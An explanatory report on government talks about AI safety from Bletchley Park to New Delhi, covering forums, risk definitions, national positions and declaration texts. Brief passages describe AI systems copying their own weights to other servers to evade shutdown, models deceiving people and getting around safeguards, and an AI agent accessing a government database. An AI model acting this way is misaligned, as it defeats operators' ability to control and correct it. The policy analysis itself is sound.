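# Talks between governments on AI safety and catastrophic risk: what they have and have not achieved

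## Forums, instruments and tests of success

In international talks on AI safety, governments discuss how to prevent severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence. The current talks began in November 2023, when 28 countries and the European Union met for the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, a wartime codebreaking site in England. The United States and China both endorsed the resulting text, *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK Government, 2023). Governments have since discussed the subject at further summits, at the United Nations, in smaller groups such as the G7, and in direct talks between the United States and China. In September 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up an AI safety channel, according to *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (CBS News, 2026). The White House added that the two leaders had agreed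 to call the technology "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI in general.

Governments have done a lot of diplomacy in three years, but most of the output so far is non-binding text. Whether they have achieved much therefore depends on what counts as an achievement.

### The risks under discussion

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A single general-purpose model can write code, summarise a contract and answer chemistry questions. The Bletchley signatories set the threshold at models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". Because the comparison is with "today's" models, a model drops out of the category once better ones arrive, though that doesn't make it any less dangerous. OpenAI's GPT-5 is a fair example of a frontier model at the end of 2025. *International AI Safety Report 2026*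 (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), the scientific assessment that governments set in motion after Bletchley, lists it among language systems.

A catastrophic risk is a chance of very large, possibly irreversible harm, such as mass casualties. One example is a pandemic caused by a pathogen that someone engineered with an AI model's help. Bengio and colleagues treat risk as probability combined with severity, so an unlikely event can still deserve a government's attention if it would kill enough people. The signatories at Bletchley acknowledged a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" but did not quantify it in deaths or money, which probably made the statement easier to sign.

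"Catastrophic" describes the size of a harm. Misuse and loss of control describe how a harm comes about.

Misuse is harm caused by people who use AI deliberately (scientific reports tend to call it malicious use). For example, a gang might have a model write malware, and the damage may be limited to one company's files. Bengio and colleagues found that criminal groups and state-associated attackers already use general-purpose AI in their operations. More severe misuse could involve weapons. In 2025 several developers released new models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons.

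Loss of control means AI systems acting against their operators' intentions in ways people cannot reliably stop. For example, a company might shut a system down, then discover that it had already copied itself to servers elsewhere and was still running. Bengio and colleagues reserve the term for cases in which regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible, and they report that experts disagree widely about the risk. Some consider even human extinction plausible, while others argue that AI will never acquire the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch the problem in time. Using evidence up to December 2025, Bengio and colleagues judged that existing systems lacked those abilities, though laboratory studies had found partial forms of them. In one study, a model given the opportunity copied what researchers had presented as its own code and weights (the numbers that make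 up a trained model) to new servers. The assessment predates every model released in 2026, so it does not cover them.

### Two meanings of systemic risk

"Systemic risk" is the term most likely to mislead a newcomer, because lawyers and scientists use it for different things.

The EU AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on AI, defines "systemic risk" as a risk specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of very powerful general-purpose models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either through a model's reach or through actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale along the value chain, meaning the businesses that build on a model and their customers.

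Under *Article 51* of the EU AI Act, a model falls into the systemic-risk class if technical evaluation finds that it has high-impact capabilities, or if the European Commission decides that it has equivalent capabilities or impact. The law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 floating point operations (single steps of arithmetic). The Commission can amend that threshold as hardware and algorithms improve.

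Recital 110 of the EU AI Act, an explanatory passage, lists the harms lawmakers had in mind: major accidents, disruption of critical sectors, serious consequences for public health, and damage to democratic processes. It also mentions models that replicate themselves and a chain reaction that could affect an entire city.

Scientific reports use the term "systemic risk" more broadly. Bengio and colleagues use it for risks that result from the widespread deployment of highly capable AI across society and the economy. Their two main cases are disruption of labour markets and the weakening of people's ability to make their own informed choices. The harm comes from millions of people and firms using the technology at once, so it can occur even if no single model is at fault. Governments also use the term this way. The Australian Government's summary page, *International AI safety report 2026*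 (2026), gives labour market risks as its example of a systemic risk.

The meaning of "systemic risk" in EU law is much closer to catastrophic risk than the scientific meaning used by Bengio and colleagues. EU law would treat a model's ability to guide a novice through making a nerve agent as a systemic risk, provided the ability is specific to the most capable models, while Bengio and colleagues classify it as malicious use. Falling demand for young writers, of which they report some early signs, is systemic in their sense. It fits the EU definition awkwardly, because somebody would have to trace it to the high-impact capabilities of particular models. Two delegations can therefore promise to "address systemic risk" while intending to do quite different work.

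### What governments can sign, and what happens if they ignore it

Regulators around the world have mostly produced ethics guidelines and non-binding recommendations, whereas the EU chose binding rules, as Smuha notes in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council*. Talks between governments have also tended to produce non-binding instruments.

A declaration is a text that governments endorse together and that creates no legal duty. A government that ignores its declaration risks embarrassment and perhaps a less friendly reception at the next meeting. The lack of legal duty usually shows in the wording. In the UK Government's text from Bletchley, the signatories resolve to cooperate and "as appropriate act", and the closest they come to setting a deadline is saying that they look forward to meeting again in 2024.

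The UN's member states adopt General Assembly resolutions by vote or consensus. The resolutions are generally recommendations to those states, which face no penalty for disregarding them, even if they voted for them. Resolutions have real force inside the UN, because the Assembly controls the organisation's budget and can create bodies and order meetings. Resolution 79/325, for example, created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance and obliged the UN to hold this conference, but did not oblige any government to make AI safer. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) describes the Dialogue as the first universal forum on the subject with a General Assembly mandate.

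Voluntary commitments are public promises, usually made by companies, that no court or agency can enforce. They cover only the parties that make them, and those parties can rewrite them. Governments sometimes base whole schemes on voluntary participation. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes a US executive order of June 2026 that sets up a framework for developers to give the federal government up to 30 days of access to certain models before release. The order expressly disclaims any mandatory licensing or preclearance. A developer who declines to take part breaks no law, so the pressure to join has to come from public criticism, the wish to stay on good terms with a large customer, or fear of a stricter law later.

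A treaty binds only the states that consent to it, normally by signing and then ratifying it under their own constitutions, so who joins matters as much as what the treaty says. It usually doesn't bind companies directly, and the ratifying state has to pass laws that apply to them. No police force enforces treaties, but a breach is a legal wrong that other states can name and respond to. If the breach is serious, the other parties may suspend their own obligations towards the state responsible, demand reparation, or go to a court or arbitrator if the parties have accepted one. Treaties often also include a formal procedure for leaving.

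Binding rules can move as well. The EU adopted the AI Act in 2024, and by the summer of 2026, Tanner and colleagues report, it had deferred the Act's duties for "high-risk" systems by 16 months. (High-risk systems are a separate category from systemic-risk models. The vocabulary doesn't help.)

### Where governments meet

| Forum | Start date | Membership | Power to bind |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI summits | November 2023 | By invitation; 28 countries and the EU at the first | None |
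| UN General Assembly | 1945; Global Dialogue on AI from July 2026 | 193 states | Over the UN's own work, generally not over states |
| UN Security Council | 1945; first meeting on AI in July 2023 | 15 states, five of them with a veto | Its decisions can bind every UN member |
| G7 | 1975; process on advanced AI from 2023 | Seven large democracies, with the EU taking part | None |
| OECD | 1961; AI principles from 2019 | Mostly high-income democracies | Formal decisions bind members; its AI principles do not |
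| Council of Europe | 1949; AI treaty open for signature from 2024 | 46 European states; others may join the AI treaty | Through treaties, over states that ratify |
| Network of testing institutes | November 2024 | Bodies from nine countries and the EU at launch | None |
| US-China dialogue | Agreed in September 2026, after one round of talks in May 2024 | Two states | None, unless the two conclude a binding agreement |

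Only the Security Council can impose duties on states that have not individually agreed to them, and the United States, China, Russia, France and the United Kingdom can each block its decisions. China does not belong to the G7, the OECD or the Council of Europe, and it was not a founding member of the testing network. That leaves the summits, the UN and the bilateral dialogue as the forums that include both the United States and China, and none of them can bind either government against its will.

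Tanner and colleagues describe all 193 UN members sitting at the same table at the Global Dialogue in Geneva in July 2026, but EJIL: Talk! puts attendance at nearly 170 states and more than 4,200 participants. The lower count of states is the better guide to turnout. According to EJIL: Talk!, the Dialogue gives states outside exclusive forums such as the G7 and the OECD a place to compare and contest the approaches made there, but does not replace those forums. The number of forums is still growing. In July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed.

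### Four questions for judging a result

A communiqué can be a success for the diplomats who drafted it without changing what any AI laboratory does. Four questions help to distinguish diplomatic success from practical effect.

- Did it put a risk on the agenda?
- Did it produce a shared written position?
- Did it oblige someone to do a specified thing by a date?
- Did anyone act differently from how they would have acted anyway?

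Agendas and written positions are easy to check, as long as one also looks at who didn't sign. An obligation needs an actor, an action and a date. The US-China incident channel is promising but doesn't yet meet this test. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November 2026 that the two sides had agreed to establish a direct line for alerting each other to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). That agreement has actors and an action, but no date. When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen nine days later, they promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough, as reported in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. The agreement to build a channel is worth having, but it will change behaviour only when one government uses the channel to send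 a warning it would otherwise have kept to itself.

Changed behaviour is the hardest thing to establish, because nobody can observe what would have happened without the summit. Governments also tend to sign what they already meant to do, so perfect compliance may only show that a promise was easy to keep. Several causes usually push the same way. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated frontier safety frameworks in 2025. In these documents, developers describe how they plan to manage risks from more capable models. Some of those companies had promised governments such documents, but they also had customers to reassure, and a few jurisdictions were beginning to turn such practices into law. The count doesn't show how much of the change was due to the promises.

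Secrecy makes the success of the talks harder to judge. Developers withhold important information, and the American process for deciding which models fall under the June 2026 order is classified. A prevented catastrophe also looks the same from outside as one that was never going to happen.

If a company delays a product it wanted to sell, or a ministry pays for work it had previously refused to fund, that is some evidence that an agreement had an effect. The evidence is stronger if documents from the time name the agreement as the reason. A comparison with similar actors who made no promise also helps.

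The *International AI Safety Report* kept loss of control on the agenda by giving it its own section, and British and Indian ministers contributed forewords. However, the Bletchley signatories had already raised issues of control before the series began. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated experts to advise on the 2026 edition, but those experts gave only technical feedback and the text does not necessarily represent any government's views, so it is not quite a shared position. The report is not binding and makes no specific policy recommendations.

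The Bletchley summit clearly changed how some officials and scientists spent their time. Governments that attended initiated the report, Britain's AI Security Institute helps to staff its secretariat, and two editions have appeared. The UN later created its own scientific panel, however, so some kind of assessment might well have been produced without the summit. It is less clear whether anyone handled a dangerous model differently after reading the report. Showing that would require a minister or a laboratory that changed a decision and gave the report as the reason.

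## How governments describe catastrophic and systemic AI risk

Speakers raised AI in 128 of the 194 statements in the UN General Assembly's main debate in September 2026. Four years earlier, only five delegations had done so, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). The speakers' concerns differed. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had just named runaway AI as an existential threat. The American president worried about regulators, while other speakers that week worried about biological weapons or dependence on a few foreign companies.

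A speech shows what a government wants others to hear, which may differ from what its officials believe. The wording still matters, because governments tend to describe a danger in the way that best supports the policy they already favour.

### The United States

The Biden administration endorsed the Bletchley Declaration in 2023, including its reference to catastrophic harm. At the Security Council's first meeting on AI, in July that year, US deputy ambassador Jeffrey DeLaurentis also said no state should use AI to "censor, constrain, repress or disempower people". He asked countries to work together on human rights risks that could undermine peace, according to ThePrint's *UN Security Council holds first meeting to address risks of artificial intelligence*.

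Donald Trump's administration still warns of tyranny, but it sees the danger in heavy regulation, whereas DeLaurentis had feared governments that turn AI on their own citizens. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told the Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to control AI centrally, as Klare reported in *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI* (2025). He also counted "so-called 'existential risks'" among the ideological fixations that he said endanger progress, according to the United Nations' *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’, Cautions Secretary-General*. He argued that heavy regulation encourages centralisation and so makes it more likely that somebody will use AI for "tyranny and conquest".

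He gave the reasoning at greater length in New Delhi in February 2026. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), he argued that a focus on safety and "speculative risks" entrenches established companies and cuts developing countries off from the AI economy. He compared AI with nuclear power, whose promise he thinks the world abandoned for decades. Different peoples have different needs, he went on, so AI governance "must be local". His remedy was for countries to adopt American chips and models and run them on their own soil, with new American finance programmes for poorer buyers. (The speech was also a sales pitch, and a fairly open one.)

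Kratsios said much less about what local rules can do against a danger from abroad. Nonzero's *Trump's Dangerous AI Nationalism*, a critical commentary, argues that sovereignty would not protect Americans from a pandemic that someone in another country had engineered with AI's help.

Some American officials remained open to cooperation. In June 2026 Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, said that the government was still talking to allies about coordinated responses to some security threats, according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026). At the UN General Assembly on 22 September, however, Trump dismissed warnings that AI could "kill us all", according to MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council*. "We're going to encourage it, not rein it in," he said, though he promised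 that the Justice Department would watch AI closely, Arab News reported.

The next day Kratsios told the Security Council that there was no reason to pause development or constrain it with "new global governance structures", according to Anews' *US ‘totally rejects’ any attempt to control ‘superintelligence’* (2026). But he also said, according to MeriTalk, that his government had worked with the leading laboratories on testing new models and had set up clearing houses to coordinate work on software vulnerabilities. His government probably would not have taken these steps if it thought the dangers were imaginary, and by then it seems to have objected mainly to the idea of a world regulator.

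Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent sounded much more worried on 10 November, in the speech that described the planned incident line with China. He spoke of shared risks and expected the two governments to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command", The Straits Times reported. This is a smaller policy change than it appears, because Kratsios had already said that international cooperation should focus on sharing best practices, according to Hürriyet Daily News (2026), and Bessent's plan involves no regulator.

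The description of the danger did change, though, because a risk that Washington shares with Beijing can't be merely an excuse for bureaucracy. Bessent was vague about which risks he meant. Apart from "serious incidents", the only specific one in The Straits Times' account is a misunderstanding between the two countries' systems. He was also speaking to the National Committee on US-China Relations a week before Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, which may partly explain his warm tone.

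### China

Chinese officials have warned about runaway AI since the Security Council's first meeting on AI, in July 2023. Ambassador Zhang Jun told that meeting that AI was a "double-edged sword" and said regulation should keep it from becoming a "runaway horse", ThePrint reported. He wanted the UN to coordinate work on guiding principles. On 19 November 2026, Xi told Trump in Shenzhen that their countries should guard against AI safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control, according to Global Times (2026), a Chinese state newspaper.

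Chinese officials put access first when they discuss development. Jia Guide, China's ambassador in Geneva, told the UN's Global Dialogue in July 2026 that governments should start from the principle that AI should benefit everyone and focus on capacity-building, which means helping countries that lack the computing power, skills or institutions to use and govern AI. He defined digital sovereignty as a country's right to choose AI products without being coerced into taking sides, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Ambassador Jia Guide Delivers Remarks on “Bridging AI Divides”* (2026).

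China's response to the September 2026 calls to slow AI development is easy to misread in English. On 12 September, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, urged AI companies to slow the advance of their models, and Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman said they agreed. Two days later, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that "fear-mongering" would only disrupt global AI governance, as translated in Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026).

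Although this wording reads like a dismissal of AI risk, Guo may have been objecting to talk of China as a threat at least as much as to talk of AI as one. The question he was answering also covered Amodei's claim that Chinese AI threatens American national security. The Chinese wording in *【ＡＩ】中國外交部：散播人工智能威脅敘事不符合任何一方利益* (2026), from the Hong Kong news service etnet, is closer to "spreading various threat narratives", and Global Times' *AI development concerns common well-being of all humanity* also uses "threat narratives".

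His answer the next day fits that reading. Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026) reports that he called on countries to "promptly strengthen safeguards to prevent it from getting out of control" and pointed to a new edition of China's AI Safety Governance Framework, which Chinese authorities had released on the 14th. ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026) adds that Guo said China takes AI's risks seriously and gives equal weight to development and security. He did not endorse a slowdown on either day.

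China's description of AI risk supports domestic rules and a leading role for the UN, where developing countries hold most of the seats. According to the Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026), China does not oppose international oversight within a UN framework. Its description does not support limits on the technology trade. Global Times reported that two Chinese ministries objected when the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to some advanced chips on 16 November. Accepting oversight in principle also requires fairly little of China until foreign inspectors can enter its laboratories, and no Chinese official offered that access in these statements.

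### The European Union and Britain

The EU's AI Act treats severe dangers as risks from particular models. At the Global Dialogue, the EU delegation focused on the individual and called for human-centred AI grounded in international human rights law. EJIL: Talk! found similar language in the statements of Australia and Uruguay, but no reference to human rights in those of Japan or Türkiye. The EU's two descriptions are compatible because the Act counts serious harm to fundamental rights as a systemic risk. Both also support legal duties over voluntary promises, because a person can claim a right against a company or a state.

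In September 2026, France convened the Security Council on frontier AI and argued that AI makes dual-use expertise (knowledge with both peaceful and harmful uses) easier to obtain in the cyber, biological and chemical fields, according to the Center on International Cooperation. If that is right, the subject belongs before a body responsible for international peace. The same week, President Emmanuel Macron told the General Assembly that every region should develop its own computing power and models, and that countries must be able to audit AI instead of relying on "a handful of private actors", according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). France therefore wants countries to be able to inspect models because it fears both catastrophe and dependence on others.

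British ministers have been more consistent about the dangers of AI than about how to address them. In 2023 Foreign Secretary James Cleverly warned that AI could help states and other groups seeking weapons, and said the world urgently needed to shape global governance. Two years later Deputy Prime Minister David Lammy told the Security Council that novel chemical and biological weapons could become accessible to "malign actors". In *We must ensure AI strengthens peace and security*, he also listed disinformation, miscalculation and unintended escalation between states. He expected superintelligence but did not warn that it might escape control. He said the only way forward was "resilience", by which he meant learning to use the tools and embedding them safely in society.

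A focus on resilience suits Britain, which tests models that others build, because it can prepare for bad outcomes without having authority over the companies that might cause them. By September 2026, Foreign Secretary Ed Miliband was putting more emphasis on the role of government. Hürriyet Daily News reported that he told the Council technology companies could not be left to protect the public, and that Britain would put AI at the centre of its G20 presidency in 2027.

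### The Group of 77

Uruguay spoke at the Global Dialogue in July 2026 for the Group of 77 and China, a coalition of more than 130 developing countries that negotiates jointly at the UN. The *Statement on behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2026) called AI "first and foremost, a development issue" and warned that computing power, data and expertise could stay in a few hands while everyone else falls further behind. It asked for permanent capacity-building, voluntary financing to pay for it, a Dialogue that leads to practical partnerships, and better coordination inside the UN. It also endorsed human oversight and safeguards against bias, provided that poorer countries get help to implement them. It did not mention biological weapons or loss of control.

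In May, at a preparatory session in New York, the same delegation had used "systemic risks" differently. In a G77 statement with the same title, it complained of algorithmic bias, opaque systems and the misuse of AI for surveillance, said that voluntary approaches alone could not deal with "systemic risks", and asked for safeguards against discrimination and exclusion. These are harms to groups of people who already use AI or are subject to it, whereas EU lawmakers had in mind a chain reaction across a city. The group also objected to measures that restrict technology flows. It named no country, but the description fits export controls on chips.

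Joint statements leave out concerns that individual members raise on their own. EJIL: Talk! notes that the group's July text doesn't mention human rights, though Uruguay, which delivered it, referred to them in its own national statement. Members have also raised graver dangers. In the Security Council debate of September 2025, according to the United Nations summary, Yemen's vice-president feared an escalation beyond anyone's control if terrorists obtained the technology. Pakistan's defence minister said that AI makes wars easier to start. Sierra Leone's foreign minister, Musa Timothy Kabba, recalled what earlier inventions such as gunpowder had done to Africans, and asked for a global framework to limit the harm from concentrating such power in so few countries and companies.

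### What the UN's consultation ranking shows

Governments seemed to have different priorities from most other groups in the UN's consultations before the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. They were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most others put safety first, according to a UN text that IT-Online published. The organisers held thematic, regional and online consultations from January 2026. On 18 March the two co-chairs, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, asked for written views, according to South Centre's *Inputs to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026). They received more than 1,500 submissions from organisations and individuals.

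The ranking probably comes from a single question, which OECD (2026) reproduced in its own submission. Respondents could tick up to four of seven themes as "priorities for urgent action and active engagement by your entity", and they did not have to rank them. Suppose 90 of 100 governments ticked capacity-building and 88 ticked safety (these numbers are invented; the UN text gives none). Capacity-building would come first, even though most of those governments also ticked safety.

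The phrase "by your entity" is also a problem because it encourages respondents to pick work they could do themselves. OECD officials did this, explaining that their selection reflected the organisation's potential contribution. A ministry in a country without an AI laboratory might consider loss of control the worst danger and still not tick safety, because it has no laboratory to supervise.

The phrase "safe, secure and trustworthy AI" also covers risks ranging from a faulty hiring tool to AI that helps someone develop a pathogen, so a government can prioritize safety without prioritizing catastrophic risk. The Global South Alliance's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), a civil society submission, calls for agreed limits on unacceptable uses of AI because of risks to human rights, democracy and societal well-being.

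The ranking is decent evidence that capacity-building had very wide support among the governments that replied. It is weaker evidence that governments care less about safety than their citizens do. Most governments represent developing countries, and if the companies and campaign groups that replied came more often from rich countries, that difference could explain much of the gap.

### Present harms and catastrophic risk

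The ranking could be read as showing that catastrophic risk is a rich-country concern that draws attention away from harms already under way. Most of the claims behind this reading come from developing countries' delegates. Algeria's foreign minister told the Security Council in 2025 that Africa has 18 per cent of the world's people but 1 per cent of its data storage and processing capacity, and that its internet coverage is 38 per cent, compared with a world average above 68 per cent. South Centre's *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) warns of growing dependence on foreign AI, some of it trained on developing countries' own data.

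For a government in that position, exclusion and dependence are immediate problems. Its diplomats have limited time, and discussing hypothetical loss of control leaves less of it for financing. Safety measures may also make these problems worse if they restrict access to chips and models. Kratsios made a similar complaint in New Delhi, saying that a focus on safety isolates developing countries. He proposed American exports as the solution, whereas the Group of 77 wants technology transfer and a central role for the UN.

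The reply is that poorer states face the same accidents with fewer defences. An engineered pathogen or malware can reach a country that has no AI industry. In September 2026, according to the Center on International Cooperation, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government health statistics database. Australia doesn't build frontier models, but it is rich and has capable security agencies. A poorer government might have had more trouble noticing the intrusion. The Group of 77 lists a lack of skills and institutions as an obstacle to development, and that lack also leaves countries less able to defend themselves.

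The reply seems right about exposure, but it doesn't settle what to fund first. Discrimination and exclusion already have victims, while the worst outcomes may never happen. Some spending helps with both current and catastrophic harms, because a laboratory that can detect an engineered outbreak can also detect an ordinary one. Other spending mostly helps with one or the other. Buying computers for a university in Freetown, for example, will not show whether the next American model can help a novice make a nerve agent. Some campaigners decline to prioritise either kind of harm, and CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue* describes a list that includes both social scoring and AI that enhances chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats.

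If anything, development crowded out catastrophic risk in Geneva. EJIL: Talk! found that the statements there contained very little about a forum to keep AI development from becoming a risk to peace or security, and it identified access to AI as the theme that could deliver commitments. The co-chairs' summary, UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, begins its list of agreed points with AI's promise for development and the divides between countries. The complaint that catastrophic risk crowds out development may have more force in smaller forums, where developing countries have fewer seats.

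### The same words for different risks

Governments that disagree this much can still endorse a common text if each can interpret the words in its own way. "Sovereignty" is one such word. Kratsios uses it to mean running American technology under local control. Jia uses it to mean freedom to choose a supplier, presumably including a Chinese one. Macron wants each region to have its own models. A delegate from a small state could applaud all three speeches without contradiction, at least until their government had to decide which systems to pay for.

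"Human control" is more ambiguous, because speakers use it with different failures in mind. When Portugal's president told the Security Council in 2025 that human control must be central to the use of force, he meant that a person should be responsible for an attack. Scientists who write about loss of control worry about losing control of the models themselves. Guo's phrase "safe, reliable and controllable", as reported by ETV Bharat, came in a sentence about laws against abuse and misuse of AI, so he probably also meant the state's control over companies and users. Bessent's "human judgment" could refer to any of these.

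Vague wording can serve an honest purpose. Negotiators who insist on a definition may end up with no text, and a shared phrase at least gives officials a reason to meet again. But governments may carry out the same phrase in different ways. If a summit agreed that AI must remain under human control, one government could comply by requiring an officer to approve every drone strike, another by making laboratories test whether their models resist shutdown, and a third by licensing chatbots. Each could fairly claim to have kept its word while thinking that the others had not yet acted.

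## The summit declarations from Bletchley Park to New Delhi

Governments that disagree about the danger of AI have endorsed common texts at four summits. Britain convened the first, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, to identify "next steps for the safe development of frontier AI", according to the UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). Britain and South Korea hosted the second in Seoul in May 2024. France held the third in Paris in February 2025, with India as co-chair, and India held the fourth in New Delhi a year later. The first was called the AI Safety Summit, the Paris meeting the AI Action Summit, and the New Delhi meeting the AI Impact Summit. By New Delhi, the number of signatories had roughly tripled and the declaration no longer included a warning of catastrophic harm.

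### How officials write a summit text

The host country chooses the summit's theme, which determines much of what the declaration can cover. France picked five topics: AI for the public interest, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust, and global governance. India chose three "sutras" (people, planet and progress) and set up seven working groups. The New Delhi declaration mostly lists the charters, playbooks and online platforms that these groups produced.

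Officials then negotiate drafts, mostly out of public view. The EU is an exception because the European Commission has to clear the wording with the member states, which leaves a written record. The Council of the European Union's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives the timetable for Paris. The Commission said in November 2024 that it intended to take part, and on 2 December the member states authorised it to negotiate. It showed them drafts on 14, 21 and 31 January, they sent written comments, and it submitted a "final version" on 4 February, six days before the summit opened. The wording still changed after that. In the version sent to delegations on 7 February, the Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), participants claim to have "worked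 towards a mapping of existing areas of AI governance", but the published statement words that sentence differently.

The timetable for New Delhi was tighter. The EU document that opened the process, listed as the Austrian Parliament's *Commission’s intention to enter into discussions* (2026), dates from 15 January 2026. By 10 February the member states had a revised draft, the Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026). The text that India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) published after the summit differs from that draft only in its list of signatories, spelling, grammar and punctuation. Officials had therefore finished negotiating the declaration before the leaders flew to New Delhi the following week.

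Negotiators had softened the text before then. The Indian summit's working group on "Safe and Trusted AI" proposed an "AI Safety Commons", a shared repository to help countries in the Global South test and deploy AI systems, according to Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026) in *For People, Planet, and Progress*, an essay collection from the think tank Carnegie India. *AI Impact Summit Raises India's Profile in Global AI Landscape* (2026), by the consultancy DGA Group, reports that this became the "Trusted AI Commons" during the negotiations, and the February draft already has the new name. The declaration also omits the word "inclusivity", a central theme of Indian Prime Minister Narendra Modi's address. DGA Group attributes these changes to "external pressure" without naming the government that applied it.

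Each government then decides whether to sign, and can sign late. New Zealand joined the Bletchley Declaration in October 2024, almost a year after the summit. A government can also sign a declaration without supporting everything that accompanies it. The EU endorsed the New Delhi text but reportedly withheld support for some of the accompanying initiatives, which it thought duplicated work at the UN.

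Summit hosts want many signatories. India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said during the summit that he expected at least 70, TIME reported. India then delayed publishing the declaration by a day to collect more signatories, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Global summit calls for secure, trustworthy, robust AI* (2026).

### The texts side by side

The Seoul summit produced two political texts, one from leaders and one from ministers, so the four summits have left five to compare.

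| Text | Signatories | Words on severe harm | Dated task | Notable absences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU; New Zealand later | "serious, even catastrophic, harm" | Meet again in 2024 | Russia |
| Seoul leaders, 21 May 2024 | 10 countries and the EU | None | None | China, India |
| Seoul ministers, 22 May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | "severe risks" from chemical or biological weapons and from models able to "evade human oversight" | Proposals on risk thresholds before the Paris summit | China, Brazil, Ireland |
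| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries and regional bodies | None | None | United States, United Kingdom |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 86 countries and two organisations at release; 90 and two by the end of May | None; refers to "potential security aspects" | None | Nigeria, Türkiye |

The signatories at Bletchley said the danger came from the "most significant capabilities" of frontier models. They were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and they named both deliberate misuse and unintended "issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". Alignment means getting a model to do what people want.

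The *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (UK government, 2024), adopted by leaders at the Seoul summit, is much more general. Ten governments and the EU called safety, innovation and inclusivity related goals, supported the creation of testing institutes, and noted safety promises companies had made at the summit. They acknowledged a "broad range of risks" but did not describe any of the severe ones.

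The ministers met the next day and endorsed the most specific description of severe risk that any of these summits has produced. In the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), they recognised that a model could "meaningfully assist non-state actors" in developing, producing, acquiring or using chemical or biological weapons. They also recognised that models might escape human oversight by getting around safeguards, manipulating and deceiving people, or copying and adapting themselves without a person's approval. The threshold proposals were only an "ambition", but they came closer than anything else in the series to being a task with a deadline.

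China's representatives attended the ministers' session in Seoul but were not part of the agreement, according to MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024). One of the two countries that matter most to the strongest wording in the summit series has therefore not endorsed it.

Singh and colleagues count 15 references to AI safety in the Bletchley declaration, 14 in Seoul's, 6 in Paris's and none in New Delhi's. These counts include the word "safe"; "safety" alone appears 12, 8, 4 and 0 times. References did fall, but the Seoul count leaves out the ministers' text, which makes the decline look smoother than it was. Governments described severe risks in more detail at Seoul than at Bletchley, and did not describe them at the later summits.

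### Paris and New Delhi

In Paris, participants praised the first two summits for advancing cooperation on AI safety and noted the voluntary commitments made there. They promised only to "keep addressing the risks of AI to information integrity" and to continue working on transparency. The statement does not mention weapons, loss of control or the thresholds that ministers had hoped to propose by then. A footnote in the 7 February version limits the statement to civil uses of AI, "in line with the approach of previous Summits".

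China signed the Paris declaration, but the United States and the United Kingdom refused. Counts of the signatories vary. Singh and colleagues list 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission, while CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* counts 61 countries and regional blocs, and HRD's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* counts 64 signatories. Some governments probably joined after the first count.

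Britain and the United States had very different reasons for refusing to sign the Paris summit's text, CSIS found. Commentators often treat their reasons as the same. CEPA's *AI summitry growth beats safety*, for example, reports that both governments thought the text would slow innovation and did too little on security. Britain wanted more from the text. A British spokesperson complained of too little "practical clarity on global governance", and the government also thought the text did not go far enough on national security. The United States apparently wanted less. It gave no official reason, according to Agence Europe's *AI summit in Paris leads to an international framework in progress*, but Vice President JD Vance used the summit to warn against "excessive regulation", as DW (2025) reported.

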